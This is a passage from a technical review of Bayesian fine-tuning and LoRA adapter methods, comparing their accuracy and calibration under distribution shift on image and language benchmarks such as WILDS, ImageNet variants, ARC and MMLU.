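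The formulas of most current adapter methods suggest that they would also avoid the worst of the problem. Laplace-LoRA keeps nearly the full prior variance in unconstrained directions, but it linearises the network, so the mean logits remain those of the original adapter. ScalaBL randomises only the strength of patterns that training has already found. TFB adds noise that depends on the length of the feature vector and not on its direction, so an unfamiliar input gets no more noise than a familiar one whose feature vector has the same length. BLoB and IVON-LoRA ignore correlations, which gives them the same partial protection as mean-field inference. An accurate sampler for the whole adapter would be most at risk.

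Good results from approximate adapters therefore don't show whether a more exact posterior would predict worse under shift. *Bayesian-LoRA* had the highest accuracy on five of six shifted datasets, but its posterior was approximate. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closer to a test because it applies a sampling method based on noisy gradient steps to adapters. A direct test would run long HMC chains on one small adapter and compare their average with the MAP adapter under the same prior, on the same shifted questions. Repeating the comparison with a prior scaled to the features' covariance, as in EmpCov, would show whether unconstrained directions caused any drop in performance.

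## What do tests on pretrained classifiers show?

Long Monte Carlo chains need too much computation to run on large pretrained networks, so tests of Bayesian fine-tuning under real-world shift use approximate posteriors. Seligmann and colleagues ran the first systematic tests in 2023, using six datasets from WILDS. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on five of them and trained networks from scratch on the sixth, where the task was to estimate wealth in parts of Africa from satellite images. On that task, every method except IVON predicted about equally well.

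### Five fine-tuning tasks from WILDS

Three of the fine-tuning tasks use images. In iWildCam, a network identifies animals in photographs from new camera traps. In FMoW, it classifies buildings and land use in satellite images from later years. In RxRx1, it identifies which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received, using images from new experimental batches. The text tasks are to detect toxic comments (CivilComments) and to predict the star ratings given by new reviewers (Amazon). Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks for the image tasks and DistilBERT, a small language model, for the text tasks.

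Bayes by Backprop (BBB) learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight by gradient descent, as BLoB does for adapters. These tests applied BBB, IVON and the Laplace approximation only to the network's classification head. Each Bayesian prediction averaged ten samples.

The table gives percentage scores on shifted data, with signed ECE in parentheses. Negative ECE values mean overconfidence. Most of the scores emphasise hard cases. The iWildCam score is macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally. The FMoW score is accuracy in the region where it is lowest, the CivilComments score is accuracy for the demographic group where it is lowest, and the Amazon score is accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile (its signed ECE covers all reviewers). The last row comes from *WILDS* (2020), in which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues introduced the benchmark and reported results for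 ordinary fine-tuning with similar networks.

| Method | iWildCam | FMoW | RxRx1 | CivilComments | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 28.0 (−14.0) | 31.0 (−52.6) | 8.3 (−26.2) | 42.0 (−35.3) | 45.3 (−6.7) |
| Deep ensemble | 31.2 (−1.5) | 34.2 (−27.1) | 12.2 (−6.1) | 41.9 (−34.9) | 45.3 (−5.8) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 27.4 (−13.8) | 30.7 (−52.0) | 8.3 (−28.8) | 32.6 (−41.7) | 44.7 (−1.9) |
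| SWAG | 30.2 (−11.7) | 30.8 (−50.0) | 8.6 (−30.1) | 44.8 (−18.4) | 43.6 (+3.1) |
| MultiSWAG | 33.7 (−3.3) | 33.8 (−27.0) | 12.6 (−7.8) | 42.9 (−18.3) | 44.3 (+4.0) |
| Last-layer Laplace | 27.0 (−5.2) | 21.2 (−59.0) | 1.0 (−9.9) | 42.4 (−34.7) | 45.5 (−6.7) |
| Last-layer BBB | 28.2 (−9.3) | 30.6 (−44.8) | 3.8 (−4.5) | 53.7 (−36.1) | 52.7 (−15.4) |
| Last-layer IVON | 26.5 (−8.4) | 30.0 (−51.4) | 0.3 (−0.9) | 48.0 (−42.1) | 45.8 (−5.3) |
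| Ordinary fine-tuning (WILDS) | 31.0 | 32.3 | 29.9 | 56.0 | 53.8 |

On the image tasks, ensembles improved accuracy and calibration the most. A single Gaussian around one solution helped much less. The ensemble members all started from the same pretrained network and differed at first only in the last layer, yet they became different enough to be useful. Putting a SWAG Gaussian around each member (MultiSWAG) added 2.5 points on iWildCam and almost nothing on the other two image tasks. Calibration remained poor, and even the ensemble was overconfident by 27 points in FMoW's worst region.

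The low signed errors on RxRx1 show why calibration should be reported alongside accuracy. Last-layer IVON had a signed ECE of −0.9 points, but its accuracy was 0.3%. Last-layer Laplace's low accuracy there was partly due to too few samples. Using 100 samples instead of ten raised it from 1.0% to 6.1%, which is still below MAP.

Ensembles did not improve accuracy on the text tasks. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that all the members settled into the same mode because they started close together. Too little training is an unlikely cause, as the CivilComments models trained for 84,000 update steps and the iWildCam models for 97,000. But both text tasks used DistilBERT, so the failure may be specific to that architecture.

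SWAG roughly halved MAP's overconfidence on CivilComments' worst group, from 35.3 points to 18.4. But averaged over all comments, MAP was already well calibrated, overconfident by only 1.2 points, and SWAG was underconfident by 15.2. Both changes are shifts of about 16 or 17 points towards underconfidence. SWAG evidently lowered confidence on comments in general, much as a higher temperature would, rather than specifically on those where the model was unreliable.

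### How strong were the baselines?

BBB's gains on text, almost 12 points on CivilComments and over 7 on Amazon, are the most striking Bayesian result in the table, but its calibration did not improve. On the worst CivilComments group, BBB made fewer mistakes than MAP but had a higher NLL (2.19 compared with 1.46) because it was more confident in the mistakes it made.

Seligmann and colleagues tested two simple explanations for BBB's advantage over MAP. Weaker weight decay improved MAP on CivilComments, but BBB still did better. On Amazon, SWAG and dropout performed about as well as MAP when restricted to the last layer, so working on the last layer alone does not explain BBB's advantage either.

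Koh and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning of DistilBERT, however, scored slightly higher than BBB on both CivilComments (56.0%) and Amazon (53.8%). BBB's advantage over MAP on Amazon was also as large without any shift. Average accuracy rose from 67.8% with MAP to 73.0% with BBB for familiar reviewers, and from 65.5% to 69.5% for new ones. These results suggest that the MAP models had not learned the task as well as they could have, and that BBB reached a better solution during training. Testing BBB's mean weights without sampling would show how much the averaging contributed. The same caution applies to RxRx1, where the MAP score of 8.3% is far below Koh and colleagues' 29.9%. On iWildCam and FMoW, the MAP baselines are closer to the published figures, and the best ensembles still beat those figures by 2 to 3 points.

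On CivilComments, information about groups helped much more than a posterior did. Group DRO, which trains the network to reduce its loss on the worst group, reached 70.0% worst-group accuracy in Koh and colleagues' tests. It requires a group label for each training comment, and Seligmann and colleagues withheld such information from all their methods. On the other datasets, where the test data came from new cameras, hospitals or years, Group DRO and two other methods designed for robustness generally failed to beat ordinary training.

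Koh and colleagues also measured how much separate training runs differ, which matters because averaging can only help if plausible models disagree. Runs varied only slightly more on shifted data, where the standard deviation between them averaged 2.6 points, than on familiar data, where it averaged 2.0. These averages leave out the two text datasets, whose scores depend on small groups. Koh and colleagues suggest that using varied training domains, and selecting models on a separate shifted dataset, may have ruled out many of the solutions that generalise badly.

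### Several adapters on one image model

The ensembles in these tests stored a full network for every member. *Bayesian Low-Rank Learning (Bella)* (Doan, Shamsi and colleagues, 2025) trains several LoRA adapters on one frozen network. It trains them jointly, using Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which adds a force that pushes similar adapters apart. Bella compares adapters by their products $BA$, so two adapters that differ only in the signs of both matrices count as the same model. To make predictions, it averages the adapters' logits, whereas a Bayesian model average would average their probabilities.

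The tests used the image encoder of CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and captions. Camelyon17, the medical test, involves finding tumour tissue in microscope images from a new hospital. For DomainNet, the encoder was fine-tuned on photographs and tested on clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches. The final column of the table is the mean over these four styles.

| Method | Camelyon17 | DomainNet photographs | DomainNet, four other styles |
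|---|---|---|---|
| One fully fine-tuned network | 90.3% | 74.6% | 46.2% |
| One adapter with a Laplace posterior | 91.6% | 83.0% | 46.6% |
| Five adapters, no repulsion | 93.1% | 82.7% | 49.1% |
| Five adapters with repulsion (Bella) | 93.6% | 84.5% | 51.9% |
| Ensemble of five full networks | 93.3% | 85.1% | 53.4% |
| Five full networks with repulsion | 94.0% | 85.4% | 53.9% |

On Camelyon17, Bella matched an ensemble of five full networks while training 1.84 million parameters instead of 567 million. Its expected calibration error was 5.3%, the same as the ensemble's and lower than the single network's 6.4%, but the comparison does not include temperature scaling. Bella's accuracy was 3.4 points higher than the single network's, with a reported variation of 2.3 points for the single network and 1.3 for Bella.

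The choice of pretrained network may matter more than the posterior. In Koh and colleagues' tests, ordinary training reached 70.3% accuracy on Camelyon17, about 20 points below the single CLIP network, although the training procedures also differed. Seligmann and colleagues left Camelyon17 out of their main comparison because they traced much of the lost accuracy to batch normalisation, which many image networks use to rescale features with statistics from the training data.

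On DomainNet, Bella was 5.7 points better than the single network on the four unfamiliar styles, but 9.9 points better on photographs. The drop from photographs to other styles therefore grew, from 28.4 points to 32.6. Much of the improvement on photographs probably came from using adapters at all, since one adapter with a Laplace posterior already reached 83.0%. That adapter was hardly better than the fully fine-tuned network on the other styles, but using five adapters did help there. The repulsive force added another 2.8 points, compared with only 0.5 for full networks, perhaps because full networks differ more without it.

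### DINOv3 fine-tuned on ImageNet

In October 2026, Marković and colleagues reported a test with a stronger baseline. They fine-tuned all of DINOv3-Huge on ImageNet for two passes through the data, with five random seeds per method. Only the last layer was Bayesian. They fitted the temperature of the ordinary layer on familiar images and kept it fixed for the shifted ones.

| Measure | Temperature scaling | VBLL | Filter |
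|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ImageNet | 88.80% | 88.66% | 89.04% |
| NLL, ImageNet | 0.389 | 0.403 | 0.374 |
| Accuracy, mean of four shifted sets | 83.23% | 83.73% | 83.95% |
| NLL, mean of four shifted sets | 0.719 | 0.704 | 0.696 |

On average across the shifted sets, both Bayesian layers were 0.5 to 0.7 points more accurate than temperature scaling, and the filter's lead over VBLL was within about one standard deviation. The filter did best on ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) and ImageNet-A (photographs that are hard for classifiers) for nearly the whole run, but on ImageNet-Sketch it ended with the worst NLL of the three, 1.33 compared with 1.29 for temperature scaling and 1.25 for VBLL.

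The filter's clearest advantage was speed. On ImageNet, it took an average of 8.7 hours to match the ordinary layer's final performance, half the 17.4 hours of the ordinary runs. Part of the speedup may come from the covariance, because the backbone learns from predictions that the covariance has softened. With frozen DINOv3-Huge features, where any accuracy gain must come from the mean weights, the filter had the best accuracy on all five datasets, including 92.9% on Stanford Cars compared with 88.4% for the ordinary layer. VBLL also has a posterior over the last layer, but its NLL was no lower than temperature scaling's on any of the five datasets, so such a posterior was evidently not enough by itself to improve on one fitted temperature.

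Detection of ImageNet-R images got worse partway through these runs, even though accuracy and NLL on those images did not. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy on the same images, whereas detection AUROC compares confidence on shifted images with confidence on familiar ones, so AUROC can fall while calibration holds steady.

Suppose a classifier gives every image a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.55 and is right exactly that often. Early in training, 80% of familiar photographs and 40% of renditions get the higher value. The model is right on 71% of the renditions, and the AUROC for separating photographs from renditions by confidence is 0.70. Later, the shares rise to 90% and 70%. Accuracy on the renditions rises to 83% and the AUROC falls to 0.60, although the model is perfectly calibrated throughout. A model that was equally accurate on renditions and photographs, with the same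 spread of confidence on both, would have an AUROC of 0.5.

The decline in AUROC does not depend on having a covariance, because the ordinary layer has none and lost about twice as much as VBLL. A team that chooses when to stop training by accuracy or NLL may therefore train past the point where detection works best.

### Distributions around the members of an ensemble

If an ensemble covers several modes and a Gaussian covers the region around one, combining them should give a better approximation of the posterior. Jordahn and colleagues tested this on networks trained from scratch, including a small BERT text model without the usual pretraining. They trained each network 30 times, built ensembles of 2 to 20 members, and added a distribution around each member using either SWAG or one of two versions of a last-layer Laplace approximation. The datasets covered images, film reviews and molecules.

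The added distributions generally helped single networks and small ensembles. With ten or more members, plain ensembles predicted familiar data better than the combined models in almost every case. The combined models were slightly better only at detecting unfamiliar inputs. These tests did not measure accuracy on shifted inputs.

The results stopped improving at 200 samples, so too few samples did not cause the problem. Shrinking all the covariances improved the predictions in almost every case, so the distributions were too wide for use in an ensemble. One likely reason is that each distribution's width was tuned to make a single network well calibrated, and an average of calibrated models can be underconfident. In the earlier example, averaging three models with independent mistakes raised accuracy from 70% to 78%. If each model has a confidence of 0.7, their averaged prediction has a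 mean confidence of only 0.62, because they often disagree.

Seligmann and colleagues saw the same effect on CIFAR-10 with networks trained from scratch. On uncorrupted test images, a plain ensemble had a signed ECE of +0.3 points, while MultiSWAG was underconfident by 9.9 points. Under the strongest corruption, the two methods had nearly equal accuracy, but the plain ensemble was overconfident by 7.5 points and MultiSWAG was underconfident by 8.2. A wider posterior can therefore offset the overconfidence that a shift causes, but the right width depends on how severe the shift is.

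*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) also found that combining separately trained networks helps more than modelling uncertainty around a single network. It tested transformers that predict entries in data tables. Ensembles improved the log probability of the true answers by 1.7–3.1% on table sizes within the pretraining range and by 1.8–2.7% beyond it. IVON and two sampling methods, which explore the region around one solution, improved it less. These models were not fine-tuned classifiers either. Fine-tuned networks start close together, which could make extra ensemble members less useful and local distributions relatively more useful, but MultiSWAG's mixed results on the WILDS tasks do not show a consistent benefit from local distributions.

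### Averaging weights instead of predictions

A team can also average weights and then run a single model. The simplest version, known as WiSE-FT, interpolates between the pretrained weights and the fine-tuned ones:

$$w(\alpha) = (1 - \alpha)\,w_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,w_{\text{ft}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

With a LoRA adapter, this means adding $\alpha BA$ to the frozen matrix instead of $BA$. The aim is to keep some of the pretrained model's general ability while gaining most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

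Interpolation has a Bayesian counterpart. Suppose the training loss, summed over the examples, is quadratic around $w_{\text{ft}}$ with the same curvature $c$ in every direction, and the prior is a Gaussian around $w_{\text{pre}}$ with precision $\lambda$. The MAP estimate is then

$$w_{\text{MAP}} = \frac{c\,w_{\text{ft}} + \lambda\,w_{\text{pre}}}{c + \lambda}$$

which is the interpolated model with $\alpha = c/(c + \lambda)$. If the curvature differs between weights, each weight has its own best $\alpha$. In the earlier example of a prior centred on pretrained weights, a weight with strong evidence moved 99.8% of the way to the value that the data favoured, and one with weak evidence moved a sixth of the way. WiSE-FT would move both by the same fraction. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) identifies this uniformity as a limitation. Estimates of curvature, which Laplace methods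 already compute, could in principle supply a separate fraction for each weight, and the resulting model would still need only one forward pass.

Model soups, which Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2022, average the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same starting point. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) notes that soups can improve accuracy on familiar and shifted data without slowing predictions. The strongest soups, however, use a validation set to choose from a large pool of fine-tuned models. The 2026 method needs only two fine-tuned models and the pretrained one, plus a small labelled sample from the target distribution. Most of the Bayesian methods above had no such sample, so a fair comparison would give them one too.

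Soups depend on the models lying in one connected region of low loss. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) found that, of the variations in fine-tuning settings, averaging models fine-tuned with different seeds worked best, but not always. Averaging across different pretrained models reduced accuracy to about chance. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), soups of independently pretrained language models also performed close to chance, while soups of models that continued training from a shared starting point slightly outperformed ensembles.

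For adapters, averaging the products $BA$ is safer than averaging $B$ and $A$ separately, because the separate matrices can cancel out when two equivalent adapters have opposite signs.

Within a region where the logits are nearly linear in the weights, a soup's logits are almost the same as the average of its ingredients' logits, so it can achieve most of an ensemble's accuracy in a single pass. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) says that averaging weights is often competitive with averaging predictions when the models are fine-tuned. But the soup discards the disagreement between its ingredients, so a posterior around the averaged weights should improve calibration and detection more than accuracy.

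SWAG allows a direct test of this because its centre is an average of weights from one training run. *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) describes an earlier interpretation that treats these weights as approximate samples from a Gaussian and their average as an estimate of its centre. In Onal and colleagues' language-model experiments, sampling around the averaged weights barely changed accuracy but greatly reduced NLL, which fits the expected pattern.

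Jordahn and colleagues made the same comparison with networks trained from scratch, ranking five methods from 1 (best) to 5 on familiar data. For a single network, adding the Gaussian to the averaged weights improved the mean rank from 3.5 to 1.4 on log probability and from 2.2 to 1.6 on accuracy. In ensembles of 20, adding the Gaussian worsened the mean rank on log probability from 2.6 to 3.1. On the molecule dataset, ensembles without the Gaussian also detected unfamiliar inputs better than ensembles with it.

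The WILDS results leave this question open for shifted data. SWAG was 2.2 points better than MAP on iWildCam, but Seligmann and colleagues did not test its averaged weights without the Gaussian, so the gain may have come from weight averaging alone. Neither they nor Marković and colleagues compared against a soup or an interpolated model. Testing SWAG's averaged weights, a soup and WiSE-FT on the same shifted data would add only one forward pass per model to each prediction, and would separate the benefit of better weights from the benefit of modelling uncertainty about them.

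## What do tests on fine-tuned language models show?

Most papers on Bayesian LoRA adapters use the same test of generalisation, which Yang and colleagues introduced with Laplace-LoRA. Researchers fine-tune a language model on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions with four possible answers, and then test it on questions from other sources. For a small shift they use ARC, which contains similar school science questions in an easy and a challenging set. For a larger shift they use MMLU, whose subjects range from law to college physics.

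The experimenter reads the model's logits for the tokens A, B, C and D and turns them into probabilities, instead of having the model write out an answer. The language model therefore acts as a four-class classifier, and the results give little evidence of how a Bayesian adapter would behave when the model writes free text.

### Laplace-LoRA with and without validation data

Yang and colleagues ran the shift test on Llama 2 7B in two ways. In the first, they trained on all 4,957 OpenBookQA questions for 5,000 steps without validation data. In the second, they set aside a fifth of the questions for validation and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. They also used these validation questions to fit a temperature and choose the width of the Laplace prior. The table averages their results over the two ARC sets and over four areas of MMLU (computer science, engineering, law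 and health).

| Method | Accuracy, ARC | Accuracy, MMLU | ECE, ARC | ECE, MMLU | NLL, ARC | NLL, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No validation data* | | | | | | |
| Ordinary adapter | 72.8% | 42.2% | 19.0% | 35.5% | 1.17 | 2.08 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 73.9% | 42.7% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 0.80 | 1.54 |
| *A fifth held out* | | | | | | |
| Ordinary adapter | 72.4% | 43.3% | 10.4% | 23.6% | 0.82 | 1.53 |
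| Temperature scaling | 72.4% | 43.3% | 7.9% | 18.2% | 0.78 | 1.41 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 72.6% | 42.6% | 5.7% | 14.1% | 0.76 | 1.34 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 72.3% | 43.4% | 4.3% | 17.2% | 0.74 | 1.39 |

Without validation data, Laplace-LoRA greatly improved calibration on both kinds of shift and hardly changed accuracy. But using validation data to choose the ordinary adapter's checkpoint helped almost as much. The ordinary adapter then had about the same NLL as Laplace-LoRA without validation data (0.82 versus 0.80 on ARC, 1.53 versus 1.54 on MMLU), even though it was trained on a fifth fewer questions. Much of the overconfidence that Laplace-LoRA corrected evidently came from training for too long.

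With validation data, Laplace-LoRA still had a small advantage over temperature scaling. Its ECE was lower on both ARC sets and on MMLU computer science and engineering, but slightly higher on MMLU law and health. A Laplace approximation over the output layer's adapter alone did better on MMLU than the full version, mainly because its ECE on law was 15.7%, compared with 23.9% for the full version.

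The ECE of temperature scaling varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 6 points on MMLU, so the fitted temperature may have depended heavily on the run. For both Laplace methods, the reported standard deviation is zero on every shifted dataset, which suggests that each was run only once.

### Separating training from averaging

Bayesian methods that learn a distribution during fine-tuning also change where the weights end up, which can improve accuracy on familiar data. Cong and colleagues tested one such method, IVON-LoRA, on commonsense questions. Average accuracy was 79.5% with the standard optimiser AdamW, 80.8% with the mean of IVON's posterior and 80.7% with weights sampled from it. The gain therefore came from training rather than from sampling weights at test time.

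The results for BLoB, which learns a Gaussian over the adapter matrix $A$, allow the same comparison under shift. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on OpenBookQA for 5,000 steps and tested BLoB with its mean weights and with ten weight samples. For the larger shift, they used the college chemistry and physics questions from MMLU. The accuracies below include the reported variation between runs, and the last two columns are averages over the four shifted datasets.

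| Method | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Chemistry | Physics | Mean ECE | Mean NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 66.2 ± 0.9% | 75.1 ± 0.9% | 40.6 ± 2.3% | 28.8 ± 1.3% | 22.5% | 1.33 |
| MAP | 69.6 ± 0.3% | 75.5 ± 0.7% | 44.8 ± 0.0% | 28.5 ± 1.2% | 20.7% | 1.31 |
| Ensemble of three | 67.3 ± 0.7% | 75.2 ± 2.0% | 43.8 ± 1.0% | 30.6 ± 2.6% | 10.9% | 1.06 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 69.1 ± 1.2% | 74.9 ± 1.0% | 44.1 ± 1.3% | 31.6 ± 0.5% | 9.8% | 1.06 |
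| BLoB, mean weights | 69.9 ± 1.2% | 76.9 ± 0.4% | 41.7 ± 2.3% | 31.9 ± 1.8% | 15.7% | 1.13 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 67.7 ± 1.1% | 76.4 ± 0.8% | 44.8 ± 1.5% | 31.6 ± 2.7% | 10.8% | 1.07 |

Averaged over the four datasets, accuracy was 52.7% for MLE and 55.1% for BLoB, both with its mean weights and with ten samples. As with IVON, training with noise accounts for the gain in accuracy, and averaging over samples adds nothing overall. The mean weights also achieved about three quarters of the reduction in NLL and more than half of the reduction in ECE that BLoB achieved with ten samples.

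Wang and colleagues conclude that sampling improves accuracy when the shift is larger. Their evidence is the chemistry result, where accuracy rose by 3.1 points, because accuracy in physics fell slightly. MMLU's college chemistry test has about 100 questions, so the rise is about three questions. On the two smaller shifts, sampling lowered accuracy by 2.2 and 0.5 points.

Even the benefit of noisy training depends on the baseline. When the baseline was MAP instead of MLE, BLoB's mean weights were only 0.5 points more accurate on average. The MAP adapter differed from the MLE one by a very weak weight decay (0.00001), so the 3.4-point gap between them on ARC-Challenge may be largely chance.

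The physics results are barely above guessing. Giving each of the four answers a probability of 0.25 would be right about a quarter of the time and have an NLL of $\log 4$, or 1.39. MLE, at 1.66, and BLoB with ten samples, at 1.46, both had a worse NLL than this, and Laplace-LoRA was only slightly better at 1.36. On such questions, a method can improve its NLL just by becoming less confident about everything.

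The comparison also leaves out temperature scaling. Laplace-LoRA, BLoB and an ensemble of three adapters all had a mean NLL of 1.06 or 1.07, so the results do not show that one way of representing uncertainty is better than another.

### Comparing results between papers

Scores from different papers are not comparable unless the base models match. With the ordinary adapter, Yang and colleagues measured 78.7% accuracy on OpenBookQA for Llama 2 7B, while Samplawski and colleagues measured 92.4% for Qwen3-8B. That gap is far larger than any difference between the methods. Cong and colleagues used a third model, Llama 3.2 3B. Baselines on the same model are needed to judge how much the posterior contributed to the high accuracy of *Bayesian-LoRA* under shift, and even a lead over those baselines could come from training alone.

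Laplace-LoRA's calibration evidently depends on details of implementation and training that vary between papers, even when the model and dataset are the same. Yang and colleagues reported an ECE of 5.4% for Llama 2 7B trained and tested on ARC-Easy, but Wang and colleagues measured 33.3% when they reimplemented the method. On ARC-Challenge, it failed to train under their shared settings, so they had to choose separate ones for it. With Qwen3-8B, Samplawski and colleagues measured 35.1% on ARC-Easy, compared with 2.8% for the ordinary adapter that Laplace-LoRA was supposed to improve.

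### Little room for improvement

In June 2026, Samplawski and colleagues published Bayesian Adaptation Gym, a single framework for comparing the methods. They trained rank-8 adapters for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and for versions that also process images. Each result is a mean over four random seeds.

Their main criticism of the usual test datasets is that fine-tuning can hardly improve on the pretrained model's scores. The table gives scores before and after ordinary fine-tuning. In SRQA, a dataset they created, the model is given a graph and must choose which of four formulas produced it.

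| Dataset | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 91.2% | 91.8% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| WinoGrande-Small | Commonsense | 51.1% | 76.0% | 1.66 | 2.61 |
| Circuit Logic | True or false output of a circuit | 38.7% | 84.2% | 2.01 | 0.29 |
| SLAKE | Yes-or-no questions on medical images | 78.9% | 89.2% | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| SRQA | Matching a formula to a graph | 67.3% | 96.6% | 1.92 | 0.09 |
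| MathVerse | Mathematics with diagrams | 50.2% | 51.3% | 1.75 | 4.76 |

On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 0.6 points, although the benchmark's detailed results for Qwen3-8B give a fine-tuned accuracy of 91.2%, which would mean no gain. There was similarly little room for improvement on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ. When a model already answers most questions correctly, a Bayesian adapter can do little except correct its confidence, and temperature scaling does that with much less computation.

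On OpenBookQA with Qwen3-8B, every method was between 91.9% and 92.5% accurate. NLL was 0.35 for the ordinary adapter, 0.22 with temperature scaling, 0.22 for BLoB and 0.21 for ScalaBL, which learns a distribution over only a few scaling factors per weight matrix. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, did about as well as the Bayesian methods on this dataset.

BLoB did better when the base model was small. On ARC-Challenge with Qwen3-0.6B, it reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 60.1% for the ordinary adapter and 62.3% for an ensemble of ten. Its NLL was 0.90, lower than the 1.06 of temperature scaling. But it did worse than the ordinary adapter on WinoGrande, where each question has two options. With the same model and 160 training examples, BLoB got 50.2% right and the ordinary adapter got 55.5%. BLoB still had the lowest ECE of all the methods there, at 2.0%, because it had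 learned almost nothing and its confidence stayed near 50%.

Results on MathVerse suggest that ordinary fine-tuning can underestimate a dataset's headroom. The ordinary adapter gained only about one point over the pretrained model, while ScalaBL reached 58.4%, an ensemble 57.1% and BLoB 56.9%. The 1,465 training problems therefore contained useful information that the ordinary adapter did not use. With 315 test problems, the standard error of each accuracy is nearly 3 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but all three methods beat the ordinary adapter by at least 5 points.

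The Bayesian methods did not help on SRQA, which had plenty of room for improvement and 10,000 training examples. The ordinary adapter reached 96.6% accuracy with an NLL of 0.09. BLoB was close behind at 96.2% and 0.10, and ScalaBL did worse, at 94.8% and 0.14. More room for improvement makes differences between methods easier to see, but it doesn't by itself favour Bayesian ones.

### From OpenBookQA to MMLU at five model sizes

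Samplawski and colleagues repeated the usual shift test with a corrected version of MMLU. They consider it a poor test of generalisation because the scores depend closely on what the base model learned in pretraining. But it allows a comparison across model sizes and includes temperature scaling, which the BLoB paper left out. The table gives averages over biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics.

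| Model size | Accuracy, MLE | Accuracy, BLoB | Accuracy, ScalaBL | NLL, MLE | NLL, temperature scaling | NLL, BLoB | NLL, ScalaBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 39.8% | 40.8% | 40.6% | 1.72 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1.7 billion | 49.1% | 49.7% | 50.8% | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| 4 billion | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.9% | 1.60 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 8 billion | 67.6% | 68.3% | 68.6% | 1.24 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
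| 14 billion | 73.0% | 72.8% | 73.7% | 1.25 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

ScalaBL was more accurate than the ordinary adapter at every model size, by about one point on average. BLoB's average gain was 0.2 points. The corrected MMLU has about 100 questions per subject, so one point is roughly five questions out of 500. All five model sizes were tested on the same questions, so their results are not independent. With the ordinary adapter, moving from the 8-billion to the 14-billion-parameter model added more than 5 points, several times what any posterior added.

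Temperature scaling had the lowest NLL at the three largest model sizes, even though Samplawski and colleagues fitted the temperature on OpenBookQA. BLoB fell further behind as the models grew. Its NLL was the same at 14 billion parameters as at 8 billion, even though its accuracy rose by more than 4 points. An ensemble of ten adapters improved on BLoB at 14 billion parameters, with an NLL of 0.68, but did much worse at 4 billion, with 1.30.

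Temperature scaling failed on corrupted images but helped the fine-tuned language models under shift, probably because the adapter was already overconfident on OpenBookQA. The temperature that corrected this flattened all the probabilities, so it also helped on MMLU, where the overconfidence was worse. With the 8-billion-parameter model, temperature scaling still left an ECE of 3.3% on OpenBookQA and 12.6% on MMLU.

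ECE is hard to interpret on such small tests. The benchmark sorts predictions into 15 bins, so with 100 questions each bin holds only a handful. If a perfectly calibrated model spread its confidences evenly between 0.4 and 1, random variation alone would give it an ECE of about 10%. The 8-billion-parameter model had an average ECE of 11.4% with Laplace-LoRA, 12.6% with temperature scaling, 14.1% with ScalaBL and 14.9% with BLoB. These values are too close to 10% to rank the methods reliably, but the ordinary adapter's 21.8% is clearly worse.

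None of these MMLU comparisons includes the model before fine-tuning, so they show how the methods compare with one another but not whether training on OpenBookQA made the model better or worse at other subjects.

### Circuits and formulas

The Circuit Logic dataset can be used to test a distribution shift that depends less on memorised knowledge. Each problem is a Boolean circuit with given inputs, and the model must decide whether the output is true or false. The same problem can appear as a diagram drawn in text characters or as a logical formula. Samplawski and colleagues trained adapters on one form and tested them on the other. With Qwen3-0.6B, all methods scored between 82% and 85% on the form used for training. The table gives the results on the unfamiliar form.

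| Method | Accuracy, circuits to formulas | ECE | Accuracy, formulas to circuits | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 83.1% | 9.2% | 62.5 ± 1.8% | 12.6 ± 2.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 83.1% | 8.7% | 62.5 ± 1.8% | 12.3 ± 3.3% |
| Ensemble of ten | 83.0% | 9.5% | 61.9 ± 0.3% | 13.5 ± 1.2% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 83.0% | 13.4% | 62.6 ± 1.6% | 13.1 ± 1.3% |
| BLoB | 82.9% | 8.6% | 63.2 ± 3.4% | 7.9 ± 2.8% |
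| ScalaBL | 82.7% | 9.5% | 62.0 ± 0.5% | 12.8 ± 0.9% |
| TFB | 76.1% | 10.2% | 60.2 ± 3.2% | 3.3 ± 1.1% |

With every method, adapters trained on circuits did well on formulas, but adapters trained on formulas lost about 20 points on circuits. To read a circuit, the model has to trace lines between symbols, and formulas give it no practice at that. If no plausible setting of the adapter lets the model read circuits, averaging over those settings won't help. Even ten adapters from separate training runs did no better than one.

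Temperature scaling also failed here to keep the ordinary adapter calibrated when accuracy dropped on circuits. Unlike the adapters trained on OpenBookQA, this adapter was already well calibrated on familiar formulas, with an ECE of 3.1%, so the fitted temperature must have been close to 1 and left its confidence almost unchanged.

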